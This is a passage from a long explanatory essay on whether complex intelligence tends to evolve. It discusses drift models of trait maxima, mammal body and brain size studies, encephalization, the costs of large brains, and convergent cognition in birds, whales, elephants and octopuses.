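| Largest of 5,000, free drift, no further splitting | 7.9 | 19 |
| Largest in a tree that keeps splitting, free drift | 7.9 | 62 |
| Largest of 5,000, pull, no further splitting | 1.7 | 1.7 |
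| Largest in a tree that keeps splitting, pull | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The formulas slightly overestimate the largest value. In half of all sets of 5,000 independent, freely drifting lineages, it would be below about 6.2 times the starting value.

The pull affects p far more than it affects the maximum. If an ability requires a tenfold increase in the trait, each lineage under free drift has about a 2 in a million chance of reaching that level within 100 million years. The chance that at least one of 5,000 lineages does so is about 1 percent, and it would take about 340,000 lineages to make the chance even. A fairly mild pull lowers each lineage's chance by about 60 orders of magnitude, to below 10^−65, and no realistic number of lineages would make up for that.

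That calculation gives every lineage the same optimum, but the tree-of-life argument assumes that lineages adapt in different ways. The benefits of a larger brain may outweigh its drawbacks for one animal and not for another, so their optima differ. If the 5,000 optima were spread as widely as free drift spreads lineages in 100 million years, the largest value would be about 8.5 times the starting value, despite the pull toward each optimum. So when the drawbacks are heavy, the largest value depends mostly on how much ways of life differ, and extra branches that share a way of life raise it little.

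None of these formulas includes Gould's wall, and the maximum rises almost as much without it. If lineages start at a floor that turns them back, the effect on the upper tail is the same as doubling N, which raises the free-drift figure from 7.9 to 8.6. The floor changes the average much more. Decreases would otherwise cancel out increases, but with the floor the average on the logarithmic scale ends up at about 1.5 times the starting value, even though lineages above the floor have no bias toward increase.

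### Relatives and the dead

The eightfold increase assumes 5,000 independent lineages, and related species are not independent.

In a tree that splits at a constant rate, shared ancestry leaves the leading term of the maximum the same as for independent lineages. It changes only a smaller correction, which grows with the logarithm of time. *From 1 to infinity* (Alban, Bovier and colleagues, 2024) gives this correction as three times larger for a standard branching tree than for independent lineages. In the example, it lowers the maximum from 7.9 to about 5.3 for the tree and to about 6.9 for independent lineages, leaving aside a constant that does not grow with time. The correction is larger for the tree because the tree has few lineages early on. After 20 million years it would have only five or six, and it's unlikely that any of them would have reached a high value, while a few of 5,000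 independent lineages would already have exceptionally high values.

The largest value is typically lower in trees that branch late. If a single lineage lasted 50 million years and then split all at once into 5,000 that lasted another 50 million, only the second period would contribute to the spread between them. The largest value would typically be about 4.3 times the starting value, though changes in the original lineage would shift the whole group up or down.

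Statisticians also use an effective number for species, which is the number of independent observations that a group of related species is equivalent to. *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018) defines it as one plus a fraction of the remaining species. The fraction is 0 if all the species amount to a single observation and 1 if they are fully independent. If the fraction were one-tenth, 5,000 species would count as about 500. The measure is meant for estimating quantities such as averages and is only a rough guide to extremes.

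A pull towards an optimum makes relatives more independent, because it erases what they inherited from their common ancestor. In the example, two species that separated 20 million years ago share 80 million of their 100 million years of history. The correlation between their values is 0.8 with free drift and about 0.06 with the 10-million-year half-life. The pull keeps each lineage closer to the optimum, but it also raises the effective number of lineages towards the real number.

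Extinction lowers the maximum among living species by leaving fewer of them. If species die out at rate μ, the number of living species grows at rate λ − μ, and the maximum among them is about σt√(2(λ − μ)). If extinction ran at half the rate of splitting, the example would have about 70 living species instead of 5,000, and its maximum would fall from 7.9 to 4.3.

The survivors may also be close relatives. *Interspecies correlation for neutrally evolving traits* (2012) calculates how similar species should be when lineages split and die out at random and the exact tree is unknown. According to *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015), extinction can raise the average correlation between freely drifting species close to 1. Thousands of living species would then provide little more information than one.

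This assumes that a species' risk of extinction doesn't depend on the trait. If species with extreme values go extinct more often, extinction also holds down the maximum directly, as it seems to do with body size.

### A test on the size of mammals

Mammals have left enough fossils for biologists to test such a model. Clauset and Erwin (2008), in *The evolution and distribution of species body size*, simulated 60 million years of mammalian history on land. At each step, two new species replace one chosen at random, and each new species' size is the ancestor's size multiplied by a random factor. No species can be smaller than about 2 grams, close to the size of the Etruscan shrew and the bumblebee bat. Each species can also die out at any step, with a probability that rises slowly with size.

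Clauset and Erwin compared body size in 1,106 pairs of extinct North American mammal species, each pair a probable ancestor and its descendant. Size increased in 615 pairs and decreased in 488. Mammals above about 32 grams had descendants that were on average about 4 percent larger, and smaller mammals had a stronger bias towards increase. The tendency of species to be larger than their ancestors is called Cope's rule.

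Clauset and Erwin lacked good enough fossil evidence for how fast extinction risk rises with size, so they chose the rate that best matched recent mammals. This made the risk for the largest species a little over 1.5 times the baseline. With this one adjustment, the model reproduced the sizes of 4,002 recent species across seven orders of magnitude. The most common size is about 40 grams, a little above the minimum, and a long tail extends to elephants and mammoths of about 10 tonnes. The model predicts slightly too many species of around 1 kilogram and slightly too few of around 300 kilograms.

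This is close to Gould's picture, but a floor and unbiased random change were not enough to fit the data, and neither was Cope's rule alone or size-dependent extinction alone. A rough calculation suggests that unrestrained drift would produce animals that are too large. Clauset, Schwab and Redner (2008), in *How many species have mass M?*, put the variance of the logarithm of size at about 0.51 for each new species. If species last 1.6 million years on average, as Clauset and Erwin estimated, then 5,000 independent lineages drifting for 60 million years from a 40-gram ancestor should include an animal of several hundred tonnes. Something must restrain the largest sizes, and in the model it is extinction. Clauset and colleagues show that, for a given number of species, the rise in extinction risk with size effectively limits how large the largest species gets, without any hard ceiling.

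Clauset, Schwab and Redner also found that their simplified model can fit the data without an upward bias. A weaker bias with a weaker extinction penalty gives much the same distribution as a stronger bias with a stronger penalty, and this also holds for 8,617 species of birds. So the sizes of living species are not enough on their own to tell a passive trend from a driven one.

McShea's tests give different results for mammals. The smallest mammals have weighed around 2 grams since at least the extinction of the dinosaurs, which suggests a passive trend, but comparisons of ancestors with their descendants show a bias towards larger size. Both results can be right, because a bias of a few percent is small compared with the random variation in size. The growth of the largest mammals was probably partly driven by this bias but came mostly from random spread in size.

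The spread varied in pace. Clauset and Redner (2008), in *Evolutionary Model of Species Body Mass Diversification*, compared the model's predictions with 569 extinct North American mammals that lived between 95 and 50 million years ago. They let time in the model run at whatever speed best matched the fossils. Model time advanced by 2.3 units between 95 and 75 million years ago and by 10.7 units in the next 20 million years, more than four times as fast. They suggest that competition from larger animals, such as dinosaurs, may have caused the early lull.

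That would be a case of incumbency, the advantage that lets the first group in a way of life keep later groups out. But the fossil record is patchy, and Clauset and Redner note that changes in the pressures on body size could produce the same pattern even if time in the model ran at a constant speed. They also found that the spread began to widen about 10 million years before the dinosaurs died out, so the dinosaurs' extinction cannot have started it. If incumbency did slow the spread, then t in the formulas depends only partly on the number of years, and a lineage may need an unoccupied way of life before it can drift far.

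### Which trait reaches the extreme

These formulas apply to any trait, including neck length, running speed and venom strength, and each trait has its own record-holder. Elephants are the heaviest living land animals, at up to about 10 tonnes, and they happen to be clever, but they could hold that record without being clever. A rising maximum leads to high cognition only if cognition is advantageous in some ways of life, as the argument assumes, and if the maximum rises far enough.

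Technological intelligence may also need several traits at once, perhaps including a capable brain, limbs that can handle tools and a social life in which skills pass between generations. A lineage that is extreme in one trait is seldom extreme in another. Suppose technological intelligence needed two unrelated traits, each at a level that one lineage in 5,000 reaches. Among 5,000 lineages, the expected number that reach that level is 1 for each trait, but only 1/5,000 for both together. The odds improve if the traits tend to evolve together, as brains and social life may well do.

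Gould thought *Homo sapiens* was "not an expected consequence" of evolution and would almost certainly not appear again if the history of life started over. In the 1994 article he went further, writing that laws of nature do not explain why the most complex living things are vertebrates rather than "persistent algal mats". On that view, the right tail of the distribution could have grown for billions of years with algae still the most complex living things. But his claim about *Homo sapiens* concerns a single species, as Simpson's did. Whether another lineage would have reached a comparable intelligence depends on the disadvantages of intelligence and on the ways of life in which its benefits outweigh them.

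## Where large brains evolved, and why most lineages lack them

Intelligence leaves no fossils, but the inside of a skull preserves the approximate size of the brain. Harry Jerison, a palaeoneurologist, spent decades measuring the braincases of living and extinct animals. Heavy animals have heavy brains whether or not they are clever, so Jerison compared each brain with what one would expect in a body of that weight. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

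EQ = actual brain mass ÷ brain mass expected for the animal's body mass

The expected brain mass comes from a formula fitted to a reference group, usually mammals. An average living mammal has an EQ of 1, and an animal with an EQ of 2 has a brain twice as heavy as that of an average mammal of its weight. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that tool use, social living, innovation and problem solving all tend to go with larger relative brain size, even in distantly related groups. EQ is therefore a rough guide to complex cognition, though it doesn't measure how many neurons a brain has or how they connect.

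EQ also depends on the formula used to calculate expected brain mass. In the usual formula, expected brain mass is proportional to body mass raised to a power, and biologists have argued for both 2/3 and 3/4. If one mammal is 1,000 times heavier than another, a power of 2/3 predicts a brain 100 times heavier, while a power of 3/4 predicts one 178 times heavier. The choice can change a large animal's EQ by a factor of nearly two, which is probably one reason published values disagree. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, puts dolphins at about 8, level with humans, whereas Mussini puts them at 4 to 5.

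### Jerison's plot and the elephant's nose

Jerison plotted the EQ of vertebrate groups over the past 200 million years, and the line leading to humans rises steeply. The common ancestor of humans and dolphins, which lived about 85 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.2. According to Lineweaver, Sagan had this work in mind when he wrote of an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record.

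Drake also thought that human-like intelligence tends to evolve. On a flight to a conference, Lineweaver, a researcher at the Australian National University, asked him for the strongest evidence. Drake answered that brains had steadily become more capable in all varieties of animals. He said mass extinctions had not set this increase back and might even speed it up, because animals with better brains cope better with sudden change. He thought that, given enough time, a planet's life could produce many intelligent species.

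Lineweaver objected that Jerison had chosen EQ because humans have the highest one. The ancestors of a species with any extreme trait almost certainly had less of it, so a plot of that trait along its ancestry will show a rise. Elephants, for example, have the longest noses among their relatives. Lineweaver invented a "nasalization quotient", nose length divided by body length, and drew it rising over 200 million years along the line that led to elephants. Nobody takes that as evidence that evolution favours long noses. Humans also have extremely small olfactory lobes, the part of the brain that handles smell, and the same method would make shrinking lobes look like a general trend.

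The human line therefore can't show a general trend towards larger brains. It would rise if the whole animal kingdom were driven that way, but also if brain size changed at random and ours happened to increase the most. The lineages that split off from ours are more informative, and Lineweaver thinks most of them stayed flat. In Jerison's plot, the lower vertebrates, archaic mammals, insectivores, prosimians (such as lemurs), monkeys and apes all keep roughly the EQ they had when they split from our line. Some lines in the plot stand for a single species, such as the dolphin, while others stand for thousands, so a plot with a separate line for every species would look even flatter.

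But three of Jerison's lines did rise after splitting from ours: the birds, the dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver redraws the plot without them and observes that all the remaining increase is on the human line, which is bound to happen once every other rising line is removed. He discounts them because they are not independent. The ancestor that humans share with dolphins already had a head, a small brain and some 500 million years' worth of genes for modifying it, so similar changes in its descendants may be weak evidence about life elsewhere. That is a fair point about shared preconditions, but the three lines still rose.

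Some of the other lines look flat only because each one stands for many species. Mussini collects estimates from fossil skulls and family trees that show several separate increases in brain size, including some in monkeys.

| Group | Earlier EQ | Later EQ | When it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New World monkeys | About 1 | 3 to 4 in spider monkeys and capuchins | Within about the last 27 million years |
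| Old World monkeys and apes | About 1 | 3 to 4 in most apes | Separately in monkeys and apes, within the last 18 million years |
| Whales and dolphins | About 0.5 in the ancestor they share with hippos | About 1.4 in the ancestor of living whales, 4 to 5 in dolphins | In two bursts, about 35 million and 15 to 20 million years ago |
| Elephants | About 0.2 in *Moeritherium*, an early relative | Roughly 2 | Between about 30 million and 8 million years ago |

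The primate figures use a version of EQ that corrects for how closely species are related, so they are not exactly comparable with the other figures. EQ can also rise because the body shrinks, without the brain growing. A dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily about half a million years ago, and was descended from larger ancestors, had an EQ of around 4, as high as a dolphin's. Mussini leaves open how much of its high EQ is due to a minimum size below which an elephant's brain would not work.

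So, as Lineweaver argued, Jerison's plot cannot establish a general rise, but increases also occurred outside our own ancestry. Lineweaver was less certain than the argument may suggest, and supported SETI partly because the fossil evidence might be interpreted differently.

Rospars (2013), in *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*, argues that measurements of the size and organization of living things, and of brains and their components, are reliable evidence that evolutionary trends are real and general. After reviewing the arguments against intelligence evolving repeatedly, he finds no compelling reason to think that f_i is exceedingly small. This is a sound reply to Mayr, because one intelligent species among 50 billion is compatible with almost any value of f_i. But the lack of a good argument for a tiny f_i is not evidence for a large one, and a real trend can still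 be passive.

### Which mammals show a trend

To tell a passive trend from a driven one, biologists need to know how often brains grew and how often they shrank along many branches. Venditti, Baker and Barton estimated this in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024), using the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species and a dated family tree.

On logarithmic scales, biologists have usually drawn a straight line through brain mass and body mass, often a different line for each order (a major group such as the primates or the rodents). Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve for all mammals fits much better. The curve flattens as body mass rises, so a given percentage increase in body mass comes with a proportional increase in brain mass that is about 44 percent smaller among the largest mammals than among the smallest. A straight line therefore overestimates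 the expected brain mass of a very large animal and makes its brain look smaller for its body than it is.

Using the curve, they estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on every branch and added up the change along each species' line of descent. If increases and decreases had been equally common, species whose lineages had changed a lot would have brains no larger, on average, than species whose lineages had changed little. Across all mammals, more change did go with larger brains. But when they let the relationship differ between ten groups of mammals, only primates, carnivores and rodents had a significant trend, and the rest of the mammals, taken together, had none. The trend was steepest in primates, about twice as steep as in rodents.

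This contradicts the Marsh–Lartet rule, a nineteenth-century idea that mammals in general have evolved larger brains relative to their bodies over time. Brain mass increased on over 80 percent of primate branches and body mass on under 65 percent, so primates' relatively large brains are not mainly a result of shrinking bodies.

On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals. The rate multiplies the variance (σ² in the formulas for a drifting trait), so the typical change over a given time is √23, or about 4.8, times as large as on an ordinary branch. The rate was also about 21 times the background on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, an African species, and 16 times on the branch leading to elephants, which lasted some 40 million years. A high rate can produce either increases or decreases, but in primates the changes were mostly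 increases for more than 55 million years, and the rapid change on the human branch started from brains that were already large.

Bats as a group, by contrast, evolved in relative brain size about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate. Venditti and colleagues suggest this may reflect the demands of flight.

Mammalian brain size therefore looks like a mixture, with a driven trend in three groups and no sign of one in the others. *Evolutionary Trends* had described this possibility, with some branches driven upwards inside a larger group that is not. The mixture helps the tree-of-life argument in one respect, because it supports the premise that selection raises cognition in some ways of life, without requiring the general push that Sagan claimed and Mayr denied.

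But species that inherit an upward bias from one ancestor are not independent trials. Venditti and colleagues trace the primate pattern to the origin of the order, so the 227 primates in their main comparison count as one trial. We need to estimate how often lineages acquire such a bias, and in these mammals three groups out of ten did.

The count of three may be too low. Three of the four groups with the most species in the comparison (rodents, bats, primates and carnivores) had a trend. Whales and dolphins contributed only 45 species, and their brains grew in two bursts, which a test for steady, repeated increases could easily miss.

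### Large bodies and the bend in the curve

If the largest animals keep getting larger, as mammals did, their brains will grow too. The sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, roughly six times as much as ours. Evolution can therefore raise the maximum brain mass easily by enlarging bodies, but because the curve bends, each further increase in body size adds less brain mass.

Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found the same bend in birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects as in mammals. One curve fitted all 4,679 species as well as separate curves for these six groups, and only 5 of 51 smaller groups departed from it. The curves for salamanders, for falcons, and for wrasses and parrotfish bend more steeply, and the one for shorebirds bends the other way. The fifth group, which includes elephants, sea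 cows, sloths and armadillos, fits the common curve without elephants and sea cows.

Including the bend can change whether a species' brain counts as large or small for its body. Without the bend, the formula predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms for a sperm whale, and the actual brain is only 65 percent of that. With the bend, the formula predicts about 7 kilograms, slightly less than the whale has. Some earlier findings about which habits go with large brains may have been side effects of body size, so biologists will have to recheck them.

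Baker and colleagues attribute the bend between species to variation within species. They studied 376 vertebrate species, each with measurements from at least ten individuals, and in 313 of them heavier individuals had heavier brains. On average, an individual 10 percent heavier than another of its species has a brain about 4 percent heavier, but the relationship is weaker in species with large bodies. Once their model separated variation within species from differences between species, the bend disappeared. Nobody yet knows why the relationship weakens with size. Metabolic rate, neuron numbers, diet and environmental temperature did not account for it.

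Selection acts on variation among individuals of a species. If brain size and body size are only loosely linked among those individuals, a lineage selected for a large body will also gain some brain size, but less and less as it grows. A lineage can evolve a large brain for its body size only through selection on the brain itself, or on a trait more closely tied to brain size than body weight is.

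### After the dinosaurs

Drake's idea that extinctions speed up the evolution of larger brains can be tested on the extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) compared mammals from before and after it. Placentals include all living mammals except marsupials and the few that lay eggs. Good skulls from the Paleocene, the first ten million years after the extinction, had been scarce. The team added CT scans of 17 Paleocene fossils, including newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado, and 17 from the Eocene, the period that followed.

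Mammals' relative brain size fell during the Paleocene, the opposite of what we would expect if cleverer animals had survived better and passed on their brains. Their brains grew, but their bodies grew faster as they took over ways of life that the dinosaurs had left empty. The decline happened separately in several early groups that have no living members. Most of the growth in their brains was probably in the parts that control a larger body. Large brains use a lot of energy and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022), would probably have been a handicap in the chaos after the asteroid struck.

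Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, which began 56 million years ago. It rose separately in early carnivores, primates, rodents, and the groups that include horses and cattle. Most of the growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses, and in a region that helps control eye movements. Meat-eaters and omnivores had been similar to plant-eaters in relative brain size in the Paleocene, but theirs became larger in the Eocene. Bertrand and colleagues think that ecosystems had filled up by then and that animals were competing more intensely.

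So the mechanism Drake proposed failed in the one case where biologists have examined it closely. An extinction might still promote large brains indirectly, by removing established species whose replacements later compete with one another, but in this case that took about ten million years. Bertrand and colleagues also caution that the extinction's effect is hard to isolate, because brain and body size began to change faster around the time the placentals originated, and when that happened is uncertain.

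Their fossils also show that inferring past brains from recent species is risky. An earlier study that did so, without Paleocene skulls, had found an increase after the extinction. The trend test by Venditti and colleagues also reconstructs ancestors from a family tree. Still, its results agree with the fossils in many ways. Carnivores, primates and rodents, the groups with a lasting trend, all grew larger brains in the Eocene. The even-toed hoofed mammals, such as cattle and deer, also had an early increase but no lasting trend, so an increase can start and then stop.

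### What a large brain costs

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal cannot easily cut the supply when food runs short. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, this energy demand can keep a species' brain small even where a larger one would help it find food, avoid predators or deal with rivals.

For a given body weight, vertebrate brains vary by a factor of more than 100, and the average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as heavy as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, doubt that the benefits of thinking can account for these differences, because birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains than fish with more complicated ones. They suspect that the groups differ mainly in how large a brain they can sustain.

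The energy needs of a large brain are hardest to meet early in life. Small young animals are easy prey, so selection usually favours fast growth, but a growing brain competes with the rest of the body for energy. A parent can ease the problem by producing larger young, which start life with more brain and more reserves, but it can then produce fewer of them with the same energy. Suppose a fish could lay either 1,000 small eggs or 100 large ones. The large eggs leave more surviving offspring only if each is more than ten times as likely to survive. That is unlikely if the parent abandons its eggs and predators eat large and small alike. Larger young become more advantageous if the parent guards the eggs or carries them inside its body.

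Song and colleagues tested this chain of reasoning on 2,580 vertebrate species. In fish and amphibians, species that took more care of their eggs had larger newborns for their body size. Larger newborns went with larger adult brains among birds, mammals, fish that carry their eggs, reptiles and amphibians that guard theirs, and sharks and rays that nourish their embryos. The researchers found no such link among cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs, in any class they tested.

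Temperature is a second obstacle to large brains. When a cold-blooded animal cools down, its body uses much less energy, but its brain's consumption falls far less, so the brain takes a larger share of the total. Brains also work less well when their temperature fluctuates. In a separate sample of 1,059 vertebrates, larger brains went with warmer bodies and larger newborns, and each effect strengthened the other. Based on Song and colleagues' coefficients, the effect of newborn size is nearly three times as large in an animal one standard deviation warmer than average as in one a standard deviation colder than average.

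This combination accounts for some puzzling cases. Coelacanths and hagfish have remarkably large young, but they are cold and have small brains. Sharks and their relatives are mostly cold-blooded, yet for their weight their brains are about as large as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves. Almost half of the species studied nourish their embryos, and many keep their bodies well above the temperature of the water, in some cases by as much as 20°C. Amphibians have small brains. Three quarters of those in the sample abandon their eggs, and most amphibians cannot warm up by basking because their skin would dry out.

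Song and colleagues also checked whether temperature was only a stand-in for metabolic rate. In birds and mammals, the classes with enough data, resting metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size, while body temperature and newborn size did. The evidence is weaker for cold-blooded animals. The researchers had to estimate the body temperature of fish from water temperature, and the effect of temperature was not statistically significant within any cold-blooded class except sharks and rays. Much of the temperature result therefore rests on comparisons between whole classes, and there are only a handful of classes, even though each contains many species.

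Comparisons between species also leave the direction of cause and effect open, which a breeding experiment can address. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. Brain size changed within a few generations. Females from the large-brained lines did better in a test of numerical learning, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The experiment involved small differences in brain size in a small fish kept in tanks, so it does not show what drawbacks a brain many times larger would have in the wild.

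### Mayr's two reasons

Mayr suggested either that selection does not favour high intelligence at all or that high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. The first suggestion looks wrong as a general claim about relative brain size. Selection is the most likely cause of the trend towards relatively larger brains in primates, which lasted tens of millions of years, and several groups of mammals evolved larger brains separately in the Eocene. But the suggestion is right about many lineages for much of their history. After the dinosaurs died out, mammals did well for about ten million years with smaller brains, relative to body size, than their ancestors had.

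Difficulty is a better explanation, but the word covers two obstacles. A trait may be difficult to evolve because the necessary mutations are so rare that a lineage might go a billion years without them, or because its disadvantages outweigh its benefits in most ways of life. The guppies suggest that the second obstacle is what limits modest increases in brain size. Ordinary populations already contain heritable differences in relative brain size, and a breeder can select for larger brains in a few generations. Wild guppies presumably keep the brains they have because fish with larger ones leave fewer young.

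Neither obstacle necessarily explains why high intelligence, in Mayr's sense, is so rare. Dolphins, apes and elephants show that several kinds of mammal can evolve large brains. But these examples do not show how hard it is for a large-brained lineage to produce a species that builds radio telescopes, and experiments on guppies cannot show this either.

The disadvantages of a large brain depend on how an animal lives, which also favours the tree-of-life argument. In the earlier example, a mild pull towards the old optimum, representing the disadvantages of a larger trait, gave each lineage a chance below 10^−65 of a tenfold increase. If warm bodies and parental care raise the optimum brain size tenfold, the same pull draws the lineage upwards, and its chance of exceeding a tenfold increase within 100 million years is close to one half.

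### Rarity and bottlenecks

If the argument is correct, we should expect the flat lineages that Lineweaver emphasizes, so they do not count against it. A low rate per lineage is a problem only if there are too few separate opportunities to make up for it.

If no animal can sustain a large brain without a warm, stable body temperature and parents that invest heavily in each of their young, then every lineage faces the same bottleneck. On a planet where no animals have these traits, more species of beetle or snail would not make large brains more likely.

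On Earth, the bottleneck does not look very narrow. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and the two groups became warm-blooded separately. Song and colleagues think birds may have done so to sustain flight, and mammals to stay active at night. The mammal case is weak evidence of how often this happens, because we would not be here if our ancestors had not become warm-blooded. The bird case is better evidence. If the average planet with animals like ours saw only 0.01 further origins of warm-blooded, provisioning animals, the chance of even one more on Earth would be about 1 percent.

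But birds and mammals share many earlier traits, including the vertebrate skeleton and nervous system, so we can't use birds to estimate how likely those traits were to evolve. As far as Song and colleagues can tell, warm blood did not evolve because it made large brains possible. If so, the conditions for large brains depend on lineages taking up flight or a nocturnal life, and a planet could have many animals that would benefit from a larger brain but none that could supply it with enough energy.

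Whether any species get through the bottleneck matters much more than how many do. Only some 17,000 of Earth's roughly 11 million living species are birds and mammals, but if brain size drifted freely, the largest change among 17,000 lineages would be more than three-quarters of the largest among 11 million, on a logarithmic scale. Even a few thousand species that can support large brains would therefore preserve most of a planet's potential for high intelligence, which would almost disappear if there were none.

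Song and colleagues compared only vertebrates, which may also be the wrong group for finding the limits on brain size. Octopuses, which Lineweaver counts among the big-brained animals, are cold-blooded, and their ancestors split from ours about 600 million years ago. If their abilities are comparable with those of clever birds and mammals, a warm body is one way to meet the energy needs of a large brain but not a requirement.

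## Complex cognition in separate lineages

The animals that biologists regard as especially clever are apes, elephants, crows, parrots, dolphins and other toothed whales, and octopuses, which are our most distant relatives in the group. Several of these lineages seem to have evolved complex cognition independently, which is the best evidence for the tree-of-life argument. A single success might have been a fluke, but five or six suggest that the chance per lineage is not so tiny, unless the lineages succeeded because of something they had all inherited. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on what kind of brain their ancestors had.

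| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Its nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | 6 or 7 million years ago for chimpanzees, about 15 million for orangutans | An ape's brain, already large for its body |
| Toothed whales | 85 to 95 million years ago, or slightly more | A small mammalian brain, with an EQ of about 0.2 |
| Elephants | Around 100 million years ago | Much the same |
| Crows and parrots | 310 to 320 million years ago | A small brain, with an EQ below 0.1 |
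| Octopuses | About 600 million years ago | Probably very simple, with no complex brain |

The dates for old ancestors are uncertain. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) puts the ancestor we share with dolphins at more than 95 million years ago, about 10 million years earlier than Lineweaver does.

### What the animals can do

Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in 2016 and tracked their eyes. In one film, a person watched a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The person went away, the figure left, and the person came back to search. The apes had seen the figure leave, but they tended to look first at the haystack where the person wrongly believed it was hiding. They may have understood that the person had a false belief, or followed a simpler rule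 that people search where they last saw something. Orangutans are more distantly related to us than chimpanzees and bonobos are, and they did this too, so the ability probably goes back to an ancestor of all the great apes. Humans are also great apes, so ape and human cognition share a single origin.

Dolphins are excellent mimics. Marino and colleagues describe an experiment in which a partition let two dolphins see each other but not each other's trainer. One trainer signalled the first dolphin to perform a behaviour, and the other signalled the second dolphin either to copy it or to do something else. The second dolphin copied both familiar and new behaviours. Dolphins also copied people, using the tail in place of a leg. In another experiment, a dolphin heard two sounds and could indicate that it was not sure which had the higher pitch.

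The neuroscientist Paul Manger has argued that whales evolved large brains to produce heat as the oceans cooled. Marino and colleagues reply that the bodies of toothed whales shrank as their relative brain size rose sharply, whereas animals in cooling climates usually get larger. The dolphins' behaviour still needs explaining, whatever first enlarged their brains.

In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested elephants in Thailand with a table of food that came within reach only if two animals pulled both ends of a rope at once. If one elephant pulled alone, the rope slipped out. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner, and they mostly did not pull when the partner could not reach the rope. In an earlier experiment that Plotnik worked on, one of three elephants used a mirror to touch a mark on her own head. Dolphins and great apes have passed similar tests, but so have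 cleaner fish, a type of small reef fish. Either some fish know more about themselves than most people would guess, or passing the mirror test does not require complex cognition.

Markus Boeckle and colleagues tested planning in New Caledonian crows in 2020. They showed the crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and let them use the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that would work over tools that had been useful before and a small piece of food. Crows can do this with brains of 6 to 15 grams. Irene Pepperberg showed a grey parrot named Alex trays of mixed objects, such as red and blue blocks and balls, and asked how many there were of one kind. Alex was right about 80 percent of the time.

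Octopuses can apparently learn by watching. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one, while untrained octopuses looked on from the next tank. The onlookers then mostly attacked the ball they had seen the others attack, without any reward. Octopuses live mainly alone, so it is unclear how they would use this ability in the wild. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether an octopus can steer an arm by sight. The animal had to reach one arm through a transparent maze, partly out of the water, to a target it could see. Most learned to do it.

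Most of these results can be explained in more than one way. Critics of the crow experiment, for example, doubt that the birds were thinking about the future. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, complain that such disputes are rarely settled, because an experiment that fits a cognitive explanation seldom rules out the others. Still, the animals solved the problems, and most of their relatives have not shown anything similar.

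### How birds and mammals build their circuits

Neuroanatomists in the early twentieth century thought that birds acted mostly by reflex. Birds have nothing like the six layers of the mammalian neocortex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found circuits very like those of the neocortex in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). In 1969 he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Some decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. He concluded that birds and mammals had evolved the circuits separately. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the two camps kept to their own methods and the debate went on for decades.

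In February 2025 two teams reported in *Science* on how the circuits develop. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron. Input neurons receive it from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), integrator neurons combine it, and output neurons send the result elsewhere. The team injected embryos at different stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. The chemical labelled the neurons forming at that time, so the team could later see where they had settled.

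The order in which neurons formed differed between the species. The input neurons formed first in the chick's DVR but after other neurons in the mouse cortex. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex became integrators, but the last to form in the visual part of the chick's DVR did not become part of the circuit. In a second sensory area of the chick, neurons formed in yet another order. Geckos had one circuit that developed like a mammal's and another that developed like the bird's DVR.

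The cells differed as well. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues measured gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons, all formed early in the pallium's development, and grouped the combined cells by similarity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, came almost entirely from one species, while all four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, mixed cells from both. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found the same contrast in a larger atlas of cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types with the other animals, but their excitatory types have diverged outside the hippocampal regions, which in mammals serve memory.

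Both teams' results suggest that birds and mammals evolved most of this wiring separately. Marco Grillo, a member of the first team, compared the circuits to bird and bat wings, which do the same job but develop very differently in the embryo (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025).

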